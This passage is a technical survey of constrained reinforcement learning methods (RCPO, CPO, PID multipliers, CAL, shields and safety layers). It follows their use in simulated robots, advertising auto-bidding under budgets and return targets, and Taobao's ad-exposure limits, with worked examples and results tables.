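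They then trained six robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with average torque limited to 25 percent. Each cell below gives the final torque and the reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed λ = 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
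| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

A single fixed penalty doesn't work across tasks. It was too weak to bring the swimmer under the limit but strong enough to eliminate the half-cheetah's reward. RCPO met the limit on three robots and exceeded it by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on the others, which Tessler and colleagues call "near feasible".

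The walker agent already met the limit without any penalty and earned a reward of 3,364, so the right penalty weight was zero. RCPO earned 592 and finished slightly over the limit. Its theorem guarantees only a policy that meets the limit, so it allows the low reward, but an advertiser would not be happy with a safety module that cut results by 82 percent and provided no protection.

### Pearl's tests

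Zhu and colleagues tested Pearl's version on four MuJoCo tasks, combining the module with the actor-critic learners TD3, DDPG and SAC. The cost of each action was its squared size, which approximates the energy it uses. They limited the discounted total cost multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which is a weighted average of the cost per step.

Tighter limits led to lower costs, and moderate limits caused no significant loss of reward. DDPG earned slightly more on the half-cheetah with a limit than without one. But Zhu and colleagues did not tune the settings, and they present the tests only as a demonstration. They plot the total cost of each run, although the limit applies to the discounted average cost, and they do not report the number of violations. The tests therefore show that the module reduces cost, but not how closely it keeps to a limit.

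Saving energy is also an easy case, because a robot may make wasted movements that it can cut without losing reward. A bidder earns its reward by spending money, so a tighter limit will usually reduce its reward more than it would a robot's.

Meta has been trying RCPO with TD3 for its ad-bidding agent, to account for advertisers' budgets. TD3 learns a single action for each state, so apart from exploration noise it can't choose randomly between a high and a low bid. This limitation matters less if the agent can bid any amount in between.

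Discounting is a bigger concern. If a bidder that acts once a minute used the robot tests' setting of γ = 0.99, a dollar spent 500 minutes into the campaign would count as less than one cent, and spending after the first day would barely count toward the limit. Every dollar counts equally against a real budget. RCPO can handle this if the multiplier responds to actual total spending, though the platform still needs its hard stop for each campaign.

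### Bounding the violation at each update

A multiplier corrects a violation only after it has happened. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead predict the cost of a new policy before adopting it. Their method, CPO, uses advantages, which measure how much more reward or cost an action brings than the current policy's average in the same state. From the current policy $\pi_k$, each update solves

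$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A_R(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_C(s,a)]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta .$$

The first constraint applies the limit to the predicted cost. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, where the prediction is reliable. $\bar D_{KL}$ measures the average difference between their action probabilities. CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at every update, so old violations don't build up in it. If the policy is over the limit and no small step can fix that, CPO ignores reward and takes a step to reduce cost. In the two-bid example, with moves of 25 points, the cost would go from 3 to 2.5 to 2 and stay there.

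Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact update can't exceed the limit by more than

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This is a real guarantee but a very loose one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the formula allows an excess of about 1,400 times ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so at ε = 0.1 the bound of 140 rules out nothing. The practical algorithm also relies on approximations, which can lead to further violations.

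CPO did better in experiments than the bound suggests. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while the same learner with a gradually adjusted multiplier often corrected too much or too little. In one test with the multiplier, a four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th update. Then it learned to run, and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations for the simplest robot but substantially reduced its reward.

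### Damping the multiplier

A simpler remedy is to keep the multiplier and make it respond sooner. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update is a form of integral control, because λ depends on the accumulated error. They add the other two parts of a PID controller, a feedback rule that engineers use in everything from thermostats to bidding software. With $e_k$ as the cost in excess of the limit after round $k$, the multiplier becomes

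$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,e_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,(J_{C,k} - J_{C,k-1})_+\big).$$

Here $I_k$ is the accumulated excess, which cannot fall below zero. The $K_P$ term responds to the present excess and disappears as soon as the excess does. The $K_D$ term responds to rising cost, even when the cost is still under the limit. In the two-bid example with $K_I = 0.6$, adding $K_P = 1.2$ reduces the number of opening rounds with a cost of 3 from four to two. The later swings are between 1.5 and 2.5 instead of 1 and 3.

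Stooke and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments with simulated robots. The proportional term damped most of the oscillation while keeping rewards high. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillation, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots received less reward.

The settings still depend on the units. If the shop measures rewards in cents but costs in dollars, the multiplier value that balances them in the example rises from 2 to 200, and the plain multiplier needs 334 rounds to pass it. Stooke and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. In one robot task, learning was then nearly identical when they made rewards ten times larger or smaller.

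### How well the methods keep their limits

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared 12 methods on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the four navigation tasks, in which robots seek goals and avoid hazards. Each cell gives the average cost and reward near the end of training. PPO-Lagrangian is the closest to RCPO because it adjusts its multiplier in the same way. CSPO, the paper's own method, adds a correction whenever the cost is over the limit.

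| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID multiplier | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 25.8, 0.5 | 32.7, −1.4 | 33.3, 0.9 | 23.4, 0.7 |
| Car, goals | 26.8, 27.7 | 24.6, 6.2 | 27.4, 26.7 | 24.0, 27.1 |
| Point, buttons | 24.1, 9.1 | 24.0, 1.4 | 25.0, 7.0 | 24.4, 10.2 |
| Point, goals | 22.0, 21.8 | 25.1, 6.4 | 26.9, 22.6 | 23.7, 23.8 |

None of the three older methods stayed within every cost limit. CPO, which has the strongest theory of the three, exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks. The PID multiplier kept costs near the limit on three tasks but lost most of the reward.

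Results during training are worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured how often each method broke its limit while learning two simulated driving tasks. With TD3, the learner Meta has been trying for bidding, a plain multiplier broke the limit 81 percent of the time on one task and 75 percent on the other. A PID multiplier reduced these rates to 70 and 73 percent. Their controller, which gradually lowers its cost target and tries to cancel out disturbances, reduced them to 41 and 71 percent. An agent like this shouldn't spend an advertiser's money while it is learning unless something else caps its spending.

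Average costs also hide bad runs. In one driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), a PID multiplier had an average cost of 13.7, but the worst tenth of runs cost 48 or more. The same tests showed no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after considerable tuning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes PID as often failing to beat the plain update. The gains that Stooke and colleagues found are real, but they may therefore not carry over to a new task without retuning.

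Tuning becomes harder with several limits, because each has its own multiplier and every change to the policy affects all the costs. *LOCU* (2026) reports tests in which PID multipliers tracked several limits stably only within a narrow range of settings. An auto-bidder with both a budget and a cost target would face this problem if it used a multiplier for each.

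## Bidding under a return target at Meituan

The original form of RCPO needs new runs after each update, because the old ones came from an earlier policy. A bidder that learned this way would spend a lot of advertisers' money on trials. An off-policy learner instead keeps old records in a replay buffer and reuses them many times. TD3, DDPG and SAC, the learners in Pearl's cost tests, are all off-policy.

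In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wu, Tang and colleagues found that off-policy learners with a Lagrange multiplier tend to underestimate cost and therefore exceed their cost limits. The researchers came mostly from Sun Yat-sen University and Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery and local-services company. They tested their remedy, the conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), on an auto-bidding task in which each advertiser sets a minimum return on spend.

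### Why estimated costs come out too low

Suppose the shoe shop's agent can choose between two bids that both lead to a total future cost of 10. Each of its two cost estimates is either 8 or 12 with equal probability, so each is right on average. When the multiplier is above zero, the agent favors the bid with the lower estimated cost. That lower estimate is 8 in three cases out of four, and 12 only when both estimates are too high. It averages 9, although the true cost is always 10. With ten such bids, the lowest estimate would be 8 almost every time.

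In general, if the estimate is $\hat Q_c = Q_c + \epsilon$ and the errors ε average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\min_a \hat Q_c(s,a)\big] \le \min_a Q_c(s,a).$$

The error also spreads backward in time, because a low estimate for one state lowers the estimates for the states that lead to it. With γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 1 at every step would add up to 99 over a long run. Reusing old records makes the errors larger, since the buffer may contain few examples of the bids the policy has just begun to favor.

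To measure the bias, Wu and colleagues trained SAC with a plain multiplier on two simulated robot tasks. They compared its estimated costs with the average cost of 100 test runs of the same policy. The estimates were far too low, and the agent did poorly at staying within its limits. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison with 1,000 runs and found the bias in CPO and the PID multiplier method too. CPO learns from fresh data, so old records can't be the only cause.

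Ordinary reinforcement learning has the opposite problem, because an agent that maximizes reward tends to pick actions whose reward it overestimates. Gao and colleagues argue that underestimating cost does more harm, since the agent then takes actions that break the limit because it estimates that they are within it. Those actions produce data that can correct the estimate, but in bidding they cost an advertiser money.

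### Errors close to the limit

An agent that overestimates the reward of every bid by 5 still picks the right bid, because the ranking of the bids doesn't change. But cost estimates have to be accurate in absolute terms, because the multiplier depends on whether the cost is above or below a fixed number.

Suppose the limit is 11, the true cost is 11.5 and the estimate is 10.5. The multiplier should rise, but the agent lowers it. Expensive bids then become more attractive, and the true cost moves further over the limit. If the true cost is 10.5 and the estimate is 11.5, the agent raises the penalty on a policy that already complies and gives up reward unnecessarily.

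RCPO partly avoids this by updating the multiplier with costs measured in actual runs. That is harder for an off-policy learner, because most costs in its buffer come from earlier policies. CAL updates its multiplier with a deliberately high cost estimate.

### An upper estimate from several networks

CAL trains several cost networks on the same data, each starting from different random weights. They tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree where data are scarce. With $E$ networks, the upper estimate is their mean plus $k$ standard deviations:

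$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}} = \bar Q_c + k\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\big(\hat Q_c^{\,i} - \bar Q_c\big)^2}.$$

UCB stands for upper confidence bound. Suppose four networks estimate a policy's cost at 8, 9, 10 and 13, and the limit is 11. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 1.87. With $k = 0.5$ the upper estimate is about 10.9, which is under the limit, so the multiplier falls. Raising $k$ to 2 puts the estimate at about 13.7, which is over the limit, so the multiplier rises.

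The upper estimate also affects which bids the agent prefers. Suppose one bid has a mean estimated cost of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a mean of 9.5 with a standard deviation of 3. At $k = 0.5$, the first counts as 10.1 and the second as 11, so the agent treats the first, more familiar bid as having the lower cost. Pearl's risk-sensitive score leaves out this uncertainty.

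If the disagreement in the example stays the same, a policy at $k = 2$ passes only if its mean estimated cost is about 7.3 or lower. When that mean is accurate, the policy leaves about a third of the permitted cost unused and misses any reward it could have gained by using it.

The upper estimate can still be too low, because the networks learn from the same records and can make the same error. If all four estimate the cost at 9 when it is really 12, no value of $k$ will correct the error. In one navigation task, the upper estimate was not above the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to how rarely costs occurred there. Purchases are also rare, so a bidder could well have the same problem.

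Gao and colleagues raise the estimate in a different way. Their agent remembers states in which it incurred costs and adds a cost to new states that resemble them. This helps with familiar risks but would do little about a kind of bid the agent has never tried. An ensemble is more useful there because it helps where the agent has little data.

### A quadratic penalty

The second part of CAL is an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual objective. Let $U$ be the average upper estimate for the current policy and μ the strength of the penalty. The agent maximizes

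$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(U-d) - \frac{\mu}{2}\,(U-d)^2$$

as long as $\lambda + \mu(U-d)$ is positive, and otherwise maximizes reward alone. In effect, each policy update replaces λ with

$$\tilde\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \mu\,(U-d)\big).$$

With λ = 3, μ = 10 and a limit of 11, the effective multiplier is 2 when the upper estimate is 10.9, 30 when it is 13.7, and zero when it is 10.7 or below. The agent therefore responds to a violation at once, and it stops cutting costs soon after it gets back under the limit, even if λ is still high from earlier. Stooke and colleagues' proportional term has much the same effect.

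Wu and colleagues prove that if μ is large enough, the policy and multiplier change more and more slowly near a locally best policy, which damps oscillation. The proof treats learning as continuous and applies only near such a policy. It also doesn't establish how large μ has to be. In the robot tests, μ was 10 on most tasks, 100 on one and 1,000 on two.

Steadier learning also gradually reduces what the agent loses by being cautious. As the agent repeatedly encounters similar situations, the networks get more data about them and their estimates converge. If the four estimates in the example became 9.8, 10, 10 and 10.2, the upper estimate at $k = 2$ would fall from 13.7 to about 10.3, and the policy would pass.

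### Results on simulated robots

Wu and colleagues tested CAL on five navigation tasks and four running tasks, where the speed limit was half the speed an unconstrained robot reached. Given the same small amount of data, CAL clearly outperformed three other off-policy methods, including SAC with a PID multiplier. It also earned about as much reward as the best of five on-policy methods, including RCPO. CAL needed 100,000 to 500,000 steps, while the on-policy methods ran for 5 million. None of the on-policy methods met the limit on every task.

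However, CAL did more computation per step. It made 20 updates per step on most tasks, while the other off-policy methods ran at their lower default rates. When the team raised those rates on two tasks, the other methods earned more reward but did not keep to their limits any better.

Both parts of CAL were necessary. At $k = 0$, violations rose substantially, and on two navigation tasks the agent never found a policy within the limit. Higher values of $k$ reduced costs, but too high a value limited reward. The default of $k = 0.5$ worked on all but one task. Without the quadratic penalty, performance fluctuated widely, while a very strong penalty slowed the growth in reward.

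*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) credits CAL with strong safety and sample efficiency, and *COP-Q* (2026) uses CAL's augmented Lagrangian for robot control.

### Four weeks of bidding

The bidding experiment used 204.8 million records from 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The platform ran each policy unchanged for a week, collecting 51.2 million records, before updating it. A bad policy would therefore stay in service for seven days, which is a good reason for caution.

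The agent's state includes the advertiser's payments and sales so far, its maximum payment and its return target. For each impression, the platform predicts the chance of a click, the chance that a click leads to a purchase, and the value of the order. The agent chooses only a weight $w$ between 0.5 and 1.5:

$$\text{bid} = w \times \frac{\text{chance of a click} \times \text{chance of a purchase} \times \text{order value}}{\text{target return}}.$$

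If the chance of a click is 2 percent, the chance of a purchase after a click is 5 percent, and the order is worth 60 dollars, the expected sales are 6 cents. With a target of 3 dollars of sales per dollar spent, the agent can bid between 1 and 3 cents. This range acts as a simple action filter. If the predictions were right, the return would be 2 instead of 3 even if the agent always bid the maximum and paid its full bid.

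The reward is the advertiser's payment, so the agent maximizes the platform's revenue, and the return target protects the advertiser. Sales count as a negative cost. A campaign starts with no sales, so it violates its target at first and can meet it only as sales come in.

Wu and colleagues compared CAL with four other methods: WCSAC, CVPO, CUP and SAC with a PID multiplier. They switched each advertiser among the policies to even out differences between advertisers. WCSAC limits CVaR instead of average cost. CVPO finds an improved policy within the limit and then trains the agent to match it, while CUP moves the policy back toward the limit after each improvement. Each cell below gives total payments, on a scale that hides the real amounts, and the violation rate.

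| Week | WCSAC | CVPO | CUP | SAC with PID | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270, 30.4% | 374, 31.7% | 433, 31.9% | 368, 32.3% | 656, 30.6% |
| 2 | 96, 25.5% | 92, 23.4% | 117, 22.6% | 105, 25.8% | 373, 23.0% |
| 3 | 0, 22.6% | 25, 21.4% | 59, 20.9% | 30, 23.1% | 209, 18.2% |
| 4 | 26, 22.7% | 51, 20.5% | 96, 19.5% | 58, 23.1% | 226, 17.3% |

CAL had the highest payments every week and the lowest violation rate in the last two weeks. The payment figures were probably shifted to hide the real amounts, with the lowest one set to 0. WCSAC has payments of exactly 0 in week 3 but a violation rate of 22.6 percent, and a policy that spent nothing would be unlikely to have that rate. If so, the differences between methods are still meaningful but the ratios are not, and the table doesn't show that CAL earned more than twice as much as CUP in week 4.

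The violation rates are still high. If they are shares of advertisers, about one in six missed its target under CAL even in the final week. One possible reason is that the published algorithm uses a single multiplier and compares an average cost with the limit. If the bidding version works the same way, advertisers who exceed their targets can offset those who fall short.

Between the first and last weeks, CAL's violation rate dropped by 13 percentage points and its payments fell by 430 units. More cautious bidding may explain some of the fall in payments, but payments fell under every method, so the market may also have changed. Because the experiment didn't vary $k$, it can't separate the two effects. It also didn't include the platform's existing bidder, so it doesn't show whether CAL would improve on what advertisers already had.

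### Planning for each campaign's own targets

Newer methods deal with each campaign's budget and target directly. Three have results on AuctionNet, a public simulation of an ad market in which 48 advertisers compete for about 500,000 impressions a day.

*HALO* (Dong, Cao and colleagues, 2025) addresses bidding at Shopee, an online marketplace where campaigns' budgets and targets differ by orders of magnitude and about a third of campaigns change theirs during the day. A bidder trained on a few typical budgets may handle the others badly.

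HALO gets around this by relabeling its trials. Suppose a trial with a budget of 100 dollars spends 140. If the bidder kept its multiplier constant throughout, that multiplier was the right one for a budget of 140. Every trial is therefore a correct example for some budget. Dong and colleagues prove that the best constant multiplier falls short of perfect foresight by less than the value of one impression, so learning from such trials loses little.

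From these examples, HALO learns two smooth curves for each situation. One gives the multiplier that would spend a given amount by the end of the day, and the other gives the sales that amount would bring. Suppose a campaign has spent 40 dollars and sold 100 dollars' worth of goods, with 60 dollars left and a target return of 3. If the second curve predicts 170 dollars of sales from spending the remaining 60, the day's return would be 270 divided by 100, or 2.7, which is below the target, so HALO lowers the planned spending. If spending 40 more dollars would bring 140 in sales, the return would be 240 divided by 80, or 3, so HALO bids with the multiplier for 40 dollars and leaves 20 unspent.

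HALO met the return target in 91.7 to 93.8 percent of cases, depending on the budget. An older reinforcement learning bidder, USCB, matched or beat it at every budget level, reaching up to 97.9 percent. But at the standard budget, HALO won 33 percent more conversions than USCB at the same compliance rate. The compliance rates are all multiples of one forty-eighth, which suggests that there were 48 test campaigns and that the gap between 93.8 and 97.9 percent would be two campaigns.

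*Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (Yang, Zuo and Kim, 2026) takes a similar approach at NAVER, a South Korean internet company. Its model forecasts the remaining traffic and how cost and value would respond to different multipliers. A small program then calculates one multiplier that would use up the budget and another that would just meet the cost target, and bids with the lower one. If the budget allows 1.2 and the cost target allows 0.9, the program uses 0.9 for the next period, and then the model forecasts again. Balseiro and colleagues recommended the same rule for controllers that react to past spending, but this version can also respond to expected changes.

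Engineers have no penalty weight to tune and can trace a violation to a particular forecasting error. Yang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the possible violation grows in proportion to those errors. Regular replanning corrects much of the error in forecast traffic, but errors in the cost or value curves persist. The log records the result of only one multiplier in each period. If the old bidder bid higher in the evening, when people buy more anyway, the model could attribute those sales to the higher bids. Yang and colleagues aim for useful predictions rather than causal estimates, and they rely on the log containing enough variety.

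The method broke its cost target in 6.5 percent of cases under normal conditions and 9.8 percent in tests where rivals had 10 percent more money or the target was 20 percent tighter. The rate rose from 8.2 to 15.3 percent for a controller that only reacts to past results, and from 10.8 to 28.7 percent for a Decision Transformer, which imitates logged bids given a desired total reward. The changes applied to whole campaigns, so the tests don't show how the method would perform if conditions changed suddenly during a campaign.

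A Decision Transformer's input includes how much value it still has to collect, but not how much it may spend to collect it. *PRO-Bid* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds the spending figure. A campaign with 100 dollars and a target of 5 dollars per purchase starts with 100 dollars to spend and 20 purchases to get. After 50 dollars and 8 purchases, it has 50 dollars left for 12 more, or about 4.17 dollars each, so it has to bid more cautiously. Removing the spending figure raised PRO-Bid's violation rate from 23 to 29 percent.

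The tests differ, so PRO-Bid's much higher violation rate can't be compared directly with the other two. Each paper also tested a Decision Transformer, which allows a rough comparison.

| Method | Violation rate | Decision Transformer in the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| HALO, standard budget | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| Generative response model, normal conditions | 6.5% | 10.8% |
| PRO-Bid, standard budget | 22.9% | 45.8% |

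The violation rate of the Decision Transformer baseline varies more than fourfold, so the methods can't be ranked by the rates in the first column. Each method cuts violations by roughly 40 to 57 percent relative to that baseline.

There is less evidence from live tests. PRO-Bid improved compliance over the existing reinforcement learning bidder in a seven-day A/B test on a large e-commerce platform. *Beyond Single-Episode Optimization* (2026) describes a 21-day test at AliExpress, where the return target applied to rolling seven-day windows, so a campaign could make up for a poor day later in the week. The new bidder planned across days, while the existing one treated each budget period separately. The share of campaigns that met their target rose by 2.02 percentage points.

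## Limits on each request and on the whole platform in Taobao's ad display

Budgets and return targets protect advertisers. A shopping site also has to consider its visitors, because every ad on a page takes the place of a product the site would otherwise have recommended. *Learning Adaptive Display Exposure for Real-Time Advertising* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studied how many ads to show each visitor, and where, on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The existing system showed every visitor the same number of ads. The researchers wanted to show more ads where they were worth more, within one limit on each request and another on the whole platform.

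One limit applies to each request, which is a visitor opening the app or swiping for more items. The other applies to the platform's total for the day. If request $i$ shows $n_i$ ads among $N_i$ items, the limits are

$$\frac{n_i}{N_i} \le \beta \ \text{ for every request } i, \qquad \frac{\sum_i n_i}{\sum_i N_i} \le \alpha ,$$

with α no larger than β. RCPO, the method in Pearl, limits only totals or averages, so Wang and colleagues needed something that could handle both.

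### A 30 percent cap with 20 and 40 percent pages

Suppose each request returns a page of ten items, and ads can make up at most 40 percent of any page and 30 percent of all items shown on the platform. The site gets 100 requests in the morning, when an ad earns 5 cents on average, and 100 in the evening, when it earns 2 cents. Three ads on every page would earn 21 dollars. Four ads on each morning page and two on each evening page would earn 24 dollars. Both plans show 600 ads among 2,000 items, exactly 30 percent.

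The second plan works only if the traffic is as expected. If 200 requests come in the morning and 100 in the evening, it shows 1,000 ads among 3,000 items, or 33 percent. The site can still meet the cap by cutting the evening pages to one ad each, but it has to keep a running count and adjust the page limit during the day.

### How the two levels work

Taobao's recommendation and advertising systems each score their own candidates. In the tests, each system supplied 15 candidates per request, and the page showed the ten items with the highest scores. The agent multiplies each ad's score by a coefficient before the two lists merge. An ad with a score of 0.6 and a coefficient of 1.5 has an adjusted score of 0.9, so it would rank above a product with a score of 0.8.

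The lower level consists of five policies that set these coefficients. Wang and colleagues trained them to fill 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 percent of each page with ads. They used DDPG and added a penalty to its critic's training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + 10\,\big(Q'(s,a) - |p-k| - Q(s,a)\big)^2 .$$

Here $p$ is the page's ad share, $k$ is the policy's target, $Q$ is the critic's estimate and $Q'$ is an older copy of it. The added term lowers an action's estimated value according to how far $p$ is from $k$. Under the 40 percent policy, a page with two ads and a page with six both have a gap of 0.2, so the penalty pulls the ad share toward the target rather than capping it.

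All five policies can learn from the same records. If ads fill 45 percent of a page's places, the page's revenue is the same whichever policy is learning from it, and only the gap from the policy's target needs recalculating. In runs with four random seeds, sharing records sped up learning and brought ad shares closer to their targets.

The upper level picks one of the five policies every hour, based on the time, the value of ads in that hour and the day's ad share so far. Its reward is the hour's revenue, plus a term at the end of the day that compares the total ad share with the cap. The upper level can therefore learn to save ads for valuable hours. Wang and colleagues use the same target for every page in an hour, accepting a less optimal result because training is easier. If the company changes the daily cap, engineers have to retrain only the upper level.

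### Results on logs and in live traffic

The main tests replayed a sample of Taobao's logged requests in their original order. The ad share was capped at 50 percent on each page and at 35, 41 or 46 percent over the day. Wang and colleagues compared choosing a lower-level policy each hour with using a single one all day and with using scores that experts had adjusted by hand. Each table cell gives one day's ad share and revenue.

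| Daily cap | Manual scores | One policy all day | Hourly choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35.6%, 143,121 | 35.6%, 290,260 | 35.8%, 308,108 |
| 41% | 41.8%, 157,120 | 41.0%, 362,676 | 41.4%, 370,914 |
| 46% | 46.4%, 167,489 | 46.1%, 399,712 | 46.7%, 420,119 |

Most of the gain came from the lower level, which more than doubled the revenue earned with manual scores. Choosing a policy each hour added another 2 to 6 percent, partly because it showed slightly more ads, and revenue per ad rose by 1 to 6 percent. With a single policy at the 35 percent cap, an ad at 10 a.m. brought in about twice as much as one at 11 p.m. Choosing the policy hourly led to 26 percent more ads in the 10 a.m. hour and 13 percent fewer in the 11 p.m. hour.

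The hourly choice exceeded all three caps by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. These misses are small, but they show that the reward encourages staying under the cap without guaranteeing it. Wang and colleagues don't report how many pages had more than five ads, so it's unclear how well the page limit held. Engineers could enforce that limit strictly by replacing the sixth ad on any page with the next recommended product.

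The revenue figures are also estimates, calculated by adding up the predicted value of each ad, corrected for its position on the page. The replay also assumes that the same requests arrive whatever ads people have already seen, so if four ads on one page make a visitor leave, it still counts the revenue from that visitor's next page. *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes much earlier work on ad placement for overlooking this carry-over effect.

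Wang and colleagues also ran a live A/B test in Taobao's "guess what you like" section, comparing their system with the one that showed everyone a fixed number of ads. With the same platform cap for both, the new system raised revenue per thousand impressions by 9 percent, the click-through rate by 3 percent and the value of goods sold by 2 percent. They report that it met the cap overall. They left the manual scores out of the comparison because those could not keep the ad share stable.

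The live system used the cross-entropy method instead of DDPG, the learner in the replay, because Taobao's software could not easily run DDPG. The cross-entropy method tried many parameter settings at once, each on its own slice of traffic, and generated new ones from the results. The 9 percent gain is good evidence for varying the number of ads, but the live experiment didn't test the DDPG policies in the table.

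### Fixed rules for pages and a price for ads

A later Taobao system enforces its page rules exactly. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchically Constrained Adaptive Ad Exposure in Feeds*, argue that reinforcement learning does well in simulations of this problem but has too many actions and parameters to adapt quickly in a large live system. Their method builds each page one position at a time, trying both an ad and a product in each. It discards any layout that breaks a rule and keeps the best few of the rest. In their simulations, the first ad could appear no higher than position 5, and neighboring ads had to be at least four positions apart.

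For the platform's total, the system charges a price ρ for each ad. It picks the layout with the highest value after subtracting this price, and shows no ads if none is worth the price. After each period it updates the price:

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho\,\Big[1 + \eta\Big(\frac{m}{m^*} - 1\Big)\Big],$$

where $m$ is the recent ad share, $m^*$ is the target and η sets the speed. If the target is 10 percent, the recent share is 12 percent and η is 0.5, the price rises by 10 percent. This is much like a Lagrange multiplier that keeps adjusting after the system goes live.

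On 10 million logged requests, one version of the system had ad shares of 8.01, 9.99 and 11.96 percent for targets of 8, 10 and 12 percent. In live tests on six Taobao pages, revenue rose by 3.6 to 11.6 percent and the value of goods sold by 1.0 to 8.7 percent compared with fixed ad positions. Chen and colleagues adjusted the balance between ads and recommendations separately on each page to get positive results, so another site may not get the same gains without similar tuning.

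The field still uses reinforcement learning, though. *Cross DQN* (2021) describes a reinforcement learning system that Meituan deployed on its feed, where the share of ads over a period is also limited.

### Shields

The system discards forbidden layouts with a simple action filter, like Pearl's `filter_action`. It can check each layout immediately because the rule concerns only the current page. A shield also blocks actions that are harmless now but make a violation unavoidable later.

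*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank that holds 100 liters. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 liters flow in per second, while 0 to 1 liter per second flows out. Once open, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, so opening it at 94 liters could let in 6 more and fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 liters.

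To build a shield, engineers specify the forbidden states and a simplified model of everything the environment could do after each action. An algorithm then solves a game against the environment to find all the states from which the agent can avoid the forbidden ones forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent in these safe states. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. With replacement, the agent may never learn to avoid forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

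The shield doesn't need the rewards or exact probabilities, but its model must include everything that can happen. If water could flow into the tank at 3 liters per second, opening the valve at 93 liters might add 9 liters and cause an overflow.

This requirement makes a shield awkward to use for Taobao's daily cap. In the earlier example, 100 morning pages with four ads each bring the running share to 40 percent. Even if the site shows no more ads that day, it needs at least 34 more requests to lower the share to 30 percent. A shield that allows for every possibility could permit the plan only if its model guaranteed those requests, which are almost certain to come but not guaranteed.

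The obvious remedy is to allow a small probability of failure, but this is much harder. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show that a common type of shield, which blocks actions that raise the risk too much in a single step, gives no guarantee about the total risk, because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

They also prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the probability of failure and never interfere with a policy that meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to room A or room B, each room has one safe action and one that always causes failure, and the limit on failure is 50 percent. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room meets the limit, but one that takes it in both always fails. When the agent is in room A, the shield has no information about what it would have done in room B.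 To guarantee the limit, the shield has to block the bad action in at least one room, which interferes with a policy that takes it only in that room and so meets the limit.

### Safety layers

A shield that replaces a forbidden action can pick any permitted one, which may be very different from what the agent chose. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, instead add a safety layer, which changes the action as little as possible. If the policy proposes action $\mu(s)$, the layer solves

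$$a^* = \arg\min_a \tfrac12\,\|a-\mu(s)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a \le C_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The current value of a safety measurement, such as temperature, is $\bar c_i(s)$, and $C_i$ is its limit. The vector $g_i(s)$ gives the predicted effect of each part of the action on the next measurement. If at most one limit requires a correction at a time, the solution is

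$$a^* = \mu(s) - \lambda\,g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top \mu(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right),$$

using the $g$, $\bar c$ and $C$ of the limit with the largest λ.

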